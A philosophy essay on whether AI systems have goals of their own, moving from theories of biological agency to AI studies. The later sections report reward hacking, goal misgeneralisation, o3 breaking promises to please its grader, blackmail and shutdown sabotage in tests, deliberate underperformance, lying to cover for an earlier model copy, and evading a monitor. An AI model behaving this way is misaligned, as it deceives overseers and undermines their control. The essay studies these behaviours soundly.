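Later writers describe in chemical terms what Kant saw in the tree. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called it autopoiesis, or self-production. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains how a single free-living cell does it:

- The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
- The proteins fold into working shapes, and the fats assemble into membranes, but only if chemical conditions inside the cell are right.
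- The membranes, and proteins embedded in them, keep those conditions right by letting nutrients in and waste out.

If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. Without transport through the membrane, for example, conditions inside the cell change, proteins no longer fold properly, and nothing replaces the membrane as it wears out. A candle flame or a hurricane also lasts by using energy. Jaeger thinks a cell differs because it uses energy to build the structures that direct its energy, and each of those structures helps to produce at least one other. Philosophers call this closure, and they call theories based on it organisational accounts.

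Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* calls thermostats "allopoietic", meaning that they produce something other than themselves. A thermostat helps produce a warm room, but it doesn't produce the metal strip inside it. That strip, left in a drawer, would still be a metal strip in fifty years, whereas a piece of membrane cut from a cell would break down.

The organisational account also distinguishes a living cell from a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that goals take the place of equilibria in self-maintaining systems. A cell in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead, whereas the marble is in equilibrium and needs no work to stay there.

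### Three conditions for agency

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed that a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system's own organisation, and not an observer's choice, determines what belongs to it and what belongs to its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system changes the terms on which it interacts with its surroundings, and does not merely undergo the interaction.
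- **Normativity:** the system regulates the interaction according to a norm or goal that its own organisation generates or sustains.

A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors are not actions because they do not follow any norm of hers. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits by its own standards, since it needs to stay warm, but the mother is the one acting.

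Interactional asymmetry is the hardest of these conditions to define. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that an agent must supply the energy for what it does, for the same reason that the soaring hawk was a problem for the 1943 scheme. Statistical measures of influence do not work well either. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way, except for a split second at the start. They therefore describe the condition with three equations:

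d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*)

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its surroundings, and *Q* is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. *F*, *G* and *H* are functions. The equations for *S* and *E* treat system and surroundings alike. The last equation is asymmetric because the system's state changes some of those conditions, *p*, during a period *T*. The diver, for example, changes her situation from standing on rock to falling through air by tensing her legs. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose to treat something as either a condition or another variable.

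The table applies the conditions to a bacterium, a thermostat and a coding agent.

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes: it makes and repairs its own membrane and contents | Yes: it changes how it swims | Yes: the swimming helps to keep it alive |
| Thermostat and heater | No: we decide whether the heater counts as part of the system | Partly: switching the heater changes how the room warms and cools | No: the householder sets the dial, and missing the target does not affect the thermostat |
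| Language model repairing a program | No: "the agent" could be the weights, one session, or the model with its tools | Largely: its edits change what it reads next | No: people supply the goal, and failure does not endanger the model |

The verdicts on the bacterium come from Barandiaran and colleagues. The verdicts on the language model broadly match those in *Transforming Agency* (2024), which applies the same conditions to ChatGPT. That paper accepts that a model whose words become its next input is less passive than one that answers once, especially if it has tools. It compares such models to things rolling downhill that can partly escape by "rewriting the landscape they roll through", but still calls them fundamentally reactive.

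Reactivity seems a weak reason to deny that artificial systems are agents. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so over time it drifts toward the source. If this fixed response makes a bacterium active enough to be an agent, a model that plans a repair and revises the plan should be active enough too. The case against the model's agency has to rest on individuality and normativity.

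For the normativity condition, it matters little that somebody else supplied the goal. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that people can take over norms from their society, as long as they internalise those norms and success or failure affects them in some way. The daughter who got her love of music from her parents would meet this condition, but a coding agent does not, because nothing happens to it if the program still doesn't work.

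That is less clear during training. A habit survives reinforcement learning only if it keeps earning reward, and Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that norms can come from the need to maintain habits or coherent behaviour, not only from biological survival. They would probably reply that the developers' procedure maintains the habit. They say that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a good model of agency. This reply has some force, since a bird's own nervous system determines which results strengthen its habits. It also means that whether a machine has goals of its own depends on how its training works, not just on whether it is alive.

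### Recent defenders

Jaeger has probably applied the life view to AI more forcefully than anyone else. He argues that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a person or organisation, even when its training is so indirect that nobody seems to have set its objective. He wants to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". His central reason, which he gave on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, July 2026), is that a computer does not have to work to stay in existence, so nothing is good or bad for it. A bacterium does have to, so sugar is good for it and toxins are bad.

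*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) reserves the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present are arguably only organisms. It describes much of what companies call agentic AI as a sophisticated facade. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) puts more weight on what a system is made of, arguing that coherent agency in living things seems to arise from fluctuating forces at smaller scales. Jaeger makes a related point that computer designers separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can, whereas a cell's genes specify enzymes that the cell needs to read those genes. These are real differences between cells and computers, but explaining how organisms become agents doesn't show that other things can't become agents in another way.

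In *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, an interview with Sheffield, Jaeger adds that people can save an AI model to a disk and restart it later, while an organism's cells keep working even when it is asleep or in a coma. Human cells do keep working in those states, but not all organisms need their cells to keep working to stay alive. Laboratories freeze a small roundworm, *C. elegans*, in liquid nitrogen and thaw it years later, and the surviving worms crawl off in search of food. After ten years with its metabolism stopped, a worm seems as hungry as any other, and its goals seem just as much its own.

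### Goals that do not help anyone survive

Written out in steps, the argument from life is as follows.

1. A system has a goal of its own only if something can be good or bad for that system.
2. Something can be good or bad for a system only if the system must keep producing itself in order to exist.
3. Only living things must keep producing themselves in order to exist.
4. So only living things have goals of their own.

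Premise 2 ties what is good for a system to its continued existence, but people pursue many goals that don't help them survive. For example, the mathematician Évariste Galois was pursuing a goal of his own when he spent the night before his fatal duel in 1832 writing out his results for a friend.

In a note on such cases, Jaeger says that most self-sacrifice in nature helps an organism's offspring or relatives. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, for example, but its colony benefits. Jaeger treats human suicide as an exception that takes great effort. The benefit to relatives explains how such self-sacrifice evolved, but the sting does nothing for the bee's own existence, which Jaeger says is an organism's primary goal. And Galois's letter did nothing for his relatives.

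Other defenders have more plausible answers. Nahas holds that an agent pursues a way of life, which involves many activities over its whole life cycle, and a human way of life can obviously include mathematics. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Both answers make having goals depend less on keeping oneself in existence, which weakens the case against machines. If Galois had a goal of his own that did nothing to keep him alive, a coding agent could have a goal of its own that does nothing to keep it running.

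A defender of the view that only living things have goals of their own could say that Galois was able to care about mathematics only because he was a living thing with needs. That may be right, but the defender would have to explain how metabolism makes caring possible. The obvious explanation is that it gives rise to feelings such as hunger and fear, but then the argument is about consciousness rather than life, since bacteria are alive and few people think they feel anything.

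### A robot that makes its own parts

Premise 3 may be true today, but engineers could make it false. Dennett's robot, which guards a sleeper for 400 years, already finds its own energy. If it also mined metal and made spare parts for itself and for the machines that make those parts, it would have to keep producing itself or stop existing.

In 2023, Jaeger accepted that a computer could imitate self-production but thought such a simulation extremely unlikely to count as alive. In the 2026 podcast, he agreed that a physical device with the relevant organisation could be built in principle, though it would need a radically different design and is not close to being built. *Modelling the Threat from AI* takes the possibility more seriously, warning that people could deliberately or accidentally develop machines that seek energy and reproduce themselves, and that these could be invasive and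 unpredictable even at well below superhuman intelligence.

If we called such a robot alive, we could keep premise 3, but the conclusion would no longer exclude machines. Otherwise, the argument supports at most a claim about the machines that exist now.

Giving an existing system a stake in its own survival also does not by itself change how it behaves. Suppose a coding agent has to pay for its servers out of the fees it earns, and its operator will delete it if the money runs out. It will respond to the next failed test exactly as before, unless something in it registers the connection between failed tests and deletion. If it does, its behaviour may change a great deal, but it could change in the same way if the agent registered a false connection and its survival was not at risk.

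### Two meanings of "own"

The word "own" in premise 1 can mean two things. A goal can be a system's own because reaching it is good for the system, or because it guides the system's behaviour through the system's own states. The piano-playing daughter met the second standard, but her brother did not.

If "own" has the first meaning, premise 1 is true almost by definition, and a thermostat has no goals of its own. If it has the second, the premise is false, because the miscalibrated thermostat brings a room to 25 degrees although nothing is good or bad for it. Bedau's proposal that a goal must be good for something conflates the two meanings, as does much of the writing on self-production.

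Even a bacterium's behavior can be directed at something that does not benefit it. The table in *Defining Agency* counts a bacterium as an agent if its swimming depends on its metabolism, and so responds to how well nourished it is. But in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals it can hardly use as food. We can predict this swimming just as well, although the bacterium gains little or nothing when it arrives. A kitten, conversely, has an interest in being warm even when its mother does all the work of warming it.

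The argument from life is more persuasive about interests than about direction. If nothing can be good or bad for a coding agent, then deleting it mid-task doesn't wrong it, however skilfully it was working. That would be a good reason to deny it moral standing, meaning a claim to have its interests considered for its own sake. But self-production may not be the right test of moral standing. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to kill bacteria by boiling water, although toxins are bad for bacteria in Jaeger's sense. Many philosophers would ask instead whether a thing can feel, and a machine that could suffer might have interests even if people supplied all its spare parts.

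Chai and Railton define agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and a system can have that capacity even if nothing matters to it. An operator deciding whether to give an agent access to a company's files needs to know if it deletes files that prevent a test from passing, even if the agent has no interests.

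## When a trained system pursues something its designers did not intend

Step 3 of the projection view says that ascribing a goal to an artefact only restates its designer's purpose. This implies that an operator predicting what an agent will do with a company's files would find no other goal more informative than what its designers wanted it to do. The designer's purpose does predict the behaviour of most machines well, most of the time. The view is tested by systems that still work competently, but toward something their designers did not intend.

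### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. An agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for anything else, so the reward matched the intended purpose exactly. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

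The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. As with the reward behind the green door, two different goals had earned the same reward throughout training.

The agent still picks up many coins, because they are often in its path. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate is very weak evidence that it is pursuing the coin.

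The agent could also have behaved this way if its goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level, not to move right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the character could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates when the character was just to the left of the wall, so it had learned something different from the part that chooses actions, despite the same training.

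A sceptic could describe the CoinRun agent without mentioning goals, as a device that keeps pressing "right" and jumps when something is in the way. That is harder to do for an agent the same researchers trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. A habit of pressing "up" and "right" would not be enough to get it there, because the route to a corner of a maze often leads away from it for a while.

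In a third game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests it could open. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though it needed only half of them to open every chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

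In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level is enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These remedies change only the training levels, and the designers' purpose stays the same.

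Langosco and colleagues set out to demonstrate this kind of failure, so the agent's behaviour did serve their purpose as researchers. But another team that wanted an agent to collect coins, and used the same levels, reward and settings, would get the same kind of agent. Because the two teams would get the same kind of agent despite having different purposes, a description of what it steers toward cannot just restate either team's purpose.

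### A boat race with the wrong reward

The CoinRun reward was correct, but designers can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the object of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing.

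The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them again just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

A defender of the projection view can handle this case by slightly changing step 3. Perhaps the goal we ascribe to an artefact restates what its designers *told* it to do, which may differ from what they wanted. Someone who read the scoring rules carefully might have predicted that the boat would chase targets instead of finishing. But the change doesn't help with CoinRun, where the agent did badly on the reward its designers had written. It also concedes a lot, because the view was supposed to be about designers' purposes, and no designer intended the boat to go round in circles.

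### Whether language models side with their graders

These examples involve small networks that only play games. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's language model o3 had learned to do whatever it believed its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic check that scores the model's work in training. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, ordinary testing cannot distinguish a model that has learned this from one that does what its developers intend.

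The researchers separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They took versions of o3 from successive stages of a single training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, not how AI models behave, so that the models could not simply imitate an example.

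Each copy then worked on a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. But once the documents led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly kept its promise, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished.

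Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between sets. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and the method correctly identified the party for each.

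The grader in the documents was fictional, and no one at OpenAI had asked for a model that breaks promises or a grader that prefers double quotation marks. These facts weaken the argument that a model that sides with the grader is still serving its developers' purpose because developers build the grader. To predict what the late version will do, we need to know what it believes about the grader, including any false beliefs.

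The experiment covers only a few kinds of programming task and only models without safety training, and the researchers cannot rule out that some other feature of the documents favoured one party. It also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### How far intended values carry over

Developers also train models to have particular values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this training carries over to situations it did not include. It tests Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotage a competitor's research.

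One approach was to train the model on dilemmas very similar to those in the test. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values cut the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with more data. But models trained on such dilemmas did not improve on separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never used blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

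Some less direct training generalised better. In one set of conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on this set reduced misbehaviour in the test as much as training on the best examples in which the model itself faced the dilemma, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also led to better results on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

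In all of these experiments, Anthropic wanted a model that behaves well everywhere. How far that purpose predicted behaviour in new situations depended on the training data. This is a problem for step 3, but also for the view that designers' purposes tell us nothing about trained systems. Kutasov and colleagues did get intended values to carry over quite far, from giving advice to taking action.

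### The badly built clock

A defender of the projection view can reply that each of these cases shows a designer's mistake. If a clockmaker cuts a gear with the wrong number of teeth and the clock gains ten minutes a day, nobody concludes that the clock wants to be early. Similarly, designers trained the CoinRun agent on unsuitable levels and gave the boat an unsuitable reward. On this view, calling the result the machine's own goal just makes a faulty product sound mysterious.

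The reply is right about responsibility, and right that the behaviour is a *failure* only relative to the designers' purpose, as with the miscalibrated thermostat. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about lines or about yellow things, but the agent usually heads for the gem in either case.

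Many breakdowns can be described simply as malfunctions. If a policy has memorised one route through a maze and starts from a different square, it wanders at random, and no goal would help us predict where it goes. Langosco and colleagues distinguished this kind of failure from goal misgeneralisation using the formula that Orseau and colleagues had devised for comparing agents with devices. They scripted paths on a grid to imitate each kind of failure. The formula gave a 99.99% probability that paths leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from an agent, compared with about 7% for paths that wandered until they happened on a memorised route. This shows that the distinction is workable, but they didn't apply the formula to the CoinRun agent itself, so the calculation doesn't show which kind of failure that agent exhibited.

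The clock belongs with the memorised route. Once we know about the gear, we can work out how wrong the clock will be next Tuesday, and assuming that it wants to be early wouldn't improve the prediction. If someone sets the clock back an hour, it doesn't speed up to regain its lead. Assuming a goal does help us predict what the maze agent will do. If we know only that its designers always put the cheese in one corner, we can tell that something may go wrong when they move it, but not what the agent will do in a maze it has never seen. If we suppose that it is heading for the top right corner, we can predict which turnings it will take. "Malfunction" describes the agent's relation to its designers' purpose, and the other goal describes where it is going, so both descriptions can be true.

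Step 1 therefore holds only in a weak form. The agent heads for the corner because of the training its designers gave it, but they did not intend it to go there when the cheese was elsewhere.

### Apes, actors and conflicting instructions

With language models, there is more reason to doubt that an unintended goal is present at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers, and found they had been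 prompting Nim without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

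Some critics object more generally to tests that give a model conflicting goals. If researchers tell a model to finish a task no matter what and also to let itself be shut down, it may waver between the two. It might waver in the same way if they told it to recommend one dessert and also that another was better. The shutdown result sounds alarming and the dessert result does not, but the two may differ only in the story. The critics also compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us little about what the actor wants.

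These criticisms do not apply to CoinRun, which has a baseline and does not involve a sinister scenario. Højmark and colleagues, writing a year later, compared matched conditions and reported how often each outcome occurred. The blackmail tests are more vulnerable because they are elaborate fictions that push the model toward one unethical act. Kutasov and colleagues themselves think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

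Several apparent cases of self-preservation have also turned out to have a duller explanation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examines an experiment by Palisade Research, in which models sometimes sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. A model has to work through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warns it that the next request will shut it down. DeepMind's researchers ran several versions with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted it as complying only if it made the request immediately:

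- With no advance instruction about shutdown, it complied 7% of the time. Otherwise it tried such things as submitting its answers early or reading the shutdown program.
- With an advance instruction to allow shutdown, it complied 84% of the time.
- With a clear statement that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, it complied in all 1,000 trials.
- It also complied in all 1,000 trials when the clear instructions added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

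If the model had a strong drive to survive, the threat of deletion should have brought the resistance back. Its written reasoning suggested a different motive. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance instruction, it mentioned needing to complete the maths task or keep its progress.

A commenter on the post objected that the clarified instructions show only that the model cares more about obeying explicit instructions than about staying on. It may still have reasoned that being shut down would stop it from finishing. The DeepMind explanation seems to require something like this reasoning, because it holds that avoiding shutdown was an instrumental goal, a means to finishing the maths problems. The re-examination removes most of the evidence for a goal of survival, but it does so by ascribing to the model a different goal, which the user had supplied. In September 2026, Anthropic reached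 a comparable conclusion about incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, but it found no evidence of goals beyond those tasks.

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson traced another apparent case of self-preservation to confusion. In their experiment, a model taking a maths test finds a document stating that if it scores above 50%, its developers will make it unlearn its skills instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of trials, and o3 did so in 31.6%. R1's written reasoning showed that it was often unsure whether the user wanted it to do badly. After the researchers changed the materials to make clear that the user did not, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3. The conclusion is less certain for o3, because the researchers could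 not read its full reasoning.

The same methods can also uncover motives that nobody expected. In another of Aditya and Gerson's tests, R1 finds a note in which an earlier copy of itself admits to tampering with an evaluation because the model was going to be used in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 falsely said no in 46.9% of trials, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a human employee. Other models showed a much smaller difference. R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions, so the researchers tentatively conclude that it was trying to be consistent with its earlier self. If so, it is unclear who would have intended it to have that aim.

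### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A model that deceives someone may not have planned to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, a learned habit is more likely. The paper raises the same question about a model trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could be a plan to evade the monitor or a reflex.

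The competing explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the situation.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result to expect if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple breakdown | Start the system somewhere new or add obstacles | It gets stuck or wanders |
| Learned reflex | Make the usual response useless | It goes on responding in the same way |
| Ambiguous instructions | State clearly which instruction has priority | The behaviour disappears |
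| Role-play | Change the character's name or remove the dramatic story | The behaviour changes with the role |
| Unintended goal | Block the usual route, or change the system's beliefs about what will work | It finds another way to the same outcome |

The cheese-seeking agent passes the last test if its goal is taken to be reaching the top right corner, because each new maze requires a new route. The late version of o3 passes a form of the same test, because its behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader changed. The evidence that language models want to survive for their own sake is much weaker, because clear instructions removed most of the behaviour that suggested it.

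Such tests can mislead if a change does more or less than the researchers intended. When Aditya and Gerson told R1 that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, it still underperformed in 34.9% of trials, because it gave more weight to the document about unlearning. In another experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number from unreliable clues, and it often cheated by opening the file that contained the answer. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5% when the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious evaluation. But the casual setting also led the model to look for a hidden trick, which encourages cheating, so the fall probably understates how much the serious setting had contributed to the cheating. It is therefore safer to test the same explanation with several different changes, and to read the model's reasoning to check whether each one had the intended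 effect.

Given Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, someone could say that the CoinRun agent wants the coin and is bad at getting it. But to predict that it will run past the coin, through the wall and onward, they would have to describe its mistakes as "whatever takes it to the right", and the coin would play no part in that prediction.

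## Whether arguments about dangerous AI need machines with goals of their own

A homing torpedo gets its purpose from the navy that fires it and doesn't benefit from hitting its target. It still pursues a goal that is against the interests of the sailors on the target ship. So step 4 of the projection view is false if a system's "own" goal has to be one that nobody else supplied, or one that benefits the system.

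A defender can instead make the weaker claim that a machine acts against people only when somebody wants it to or when it breaks down. But according to the best-known arguments about advanced AI, a machine could work competently against the well-meaning people who gave it a harmless goal, somewhat as Dennett's robot might turn against its sleeper.

### The chess robot and its plug

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which Omohundro compares to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot would try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more games.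 It would also break into other machines to copy itself and resist any change to its goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) bases a more careful version on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so even a brilliant system might aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. Together they give the following argument.

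- (a) A highly capable system has some final goal, and chooses its actions by predicting which will best achieve it.
- (b) For many different final goals, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps operating, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources.
- (c) A capable enough system will recognise this.
- (d) So it will tend to pursue these things as instrumental goals, whatever its final goal is.
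- (e) People can switch the system off or change its goal, and they use resources that it could use.
- (f) So in some situations it will act against people's interests, even if its final goal has nothing to do with them.

The word "goal" first appears in (a), and the rest of the argument depends on what it means there. Omohundro's argument applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system is a neural network or something else. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he allows that a very capable system might have nothing clearly corresponding to human beliefs and desires. He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return is useful to almost everyone, but nobody has a drive to do it. So a goal in (a) is an outcome that the system uses to choose between the futures it predicts. A thermostat doesn't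 have a goal in this sense. A system can have one without feeling anything, and it doesn't matter who supplied it.

A modest goal does not necessarily keep an agent from using more and more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. The first check might raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%, and the second to 99.99%. The gains shrink quickly, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. Even a small downside would give it one. If each check were as bad for the agent as losing 0.1 percentage points of confidence, it would make only the first check.

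### Searle's review

In October 2014, John Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *The New York Review of Books*. He wrote that we are in no real danger of computers rising up and killing us, because they literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that a computer can fly aeroplanes or win at chess without being conscious. But he thought that worrying about a malicious superintelligence makes sense only if its malice is real, which requires consciousness. This follows from his view that what computers do is observer-relative. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* gives the example of a machine's output of 4 for 2 plus 2, which has no significance until a person interprets it.

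Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argued against Searle that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle's own examples support this reply. An autopilot that flies into a mountain kills the passengers whether or not it is conscious. And if a chess program can lay traps for an opponent without real motives, Searle needs to explain why a more capable program could not do so outside chess. Lack of consciousness can't be the explanation, because it did not prevent the chess program from laying traps.

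Searle also misreads Omohundro and Bostrom, neither of whom assumes that the machine is malicious. The chess robot need not be hostile to the person trying to unplug it. Bostrom warns against expecting machines to have human motives, and borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that old science fiction magazine covers showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, as if an insect would find a woman attractive.

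Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They use a deliberately thin notion of wanting. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers the world toward it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it has feelings. Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), quotes its example of the chess program Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Stockfish as "wanting" to win when it defends its pieces, exploits its opponent's weaknesses and ends up winning.

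*If Anyone Builds It* also separates a machine's goals from its makers'. It points out that the engineers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, wanted to beat Garry Kasparov to become famous and get promoted. Deep Blue did not want them to be famous, but the machine, not the engineers, searched through possible moves and steered the pieces.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow is unconvinced. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, he argues that a computer only follows simple instructions, and that our inability to understand a complex program is not evidence that it has desires. He says that if an AI system seems to pursue goals, this comes from its training, and that treating the system as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

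Yudkowsky and Soares could accept everything in this objection about how computers work. A torpedo's circuits also only obey the laws of physics, but a captain who sees the torpedo turning toward the ship should still expect it to keep turning. Knowing how it follows the ship is no reason to expect it to stop. One reader of Fortnow's post asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, the fact that a system follows simple rules doesn't show that it lacks goals.

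The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, makes a different objection that resembles the argument from life. He says an AI system's deception serves no selfish goal, because no cohesive agent's survival is at stake in a process of differential replication. But the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on selfishness, since the chess robot protects itself for the sake of chess. Boudry also objects that nearly all scenarios of AI domination tacitly assume that AI systems will be autonomous agents with "unitary" goals. This objection is harder to answer. Stockfish has a single goal because its makers gave it a single measure of success, but it is much less clear that a language model has one.

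### Ends imposed from outside

The projection view and the argument about useful means are usually opposed, but Willem Fourie combines them in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*. Fourie accepts that an AI system's ends come from outside it, through design, training and use, just as a bed's purpose comes from outside the wood. But he argues that instrumental goals can still arise through what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams in a suitable arrangement. Similarly, if training rewards a system for planning far ahead, and people then run it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to achieve its end, even though no designer specified this.

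Fourie thinks other instrumental goals could arise by accident, when training, users' requests and the surrounding infrastructure interact in ways nobody foresaw. Aristotle's example of such an accident is a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that we should manage instrumental goals, for example by reducing how far ahead systems plan, rather than expect to remove them like bugs in a program.

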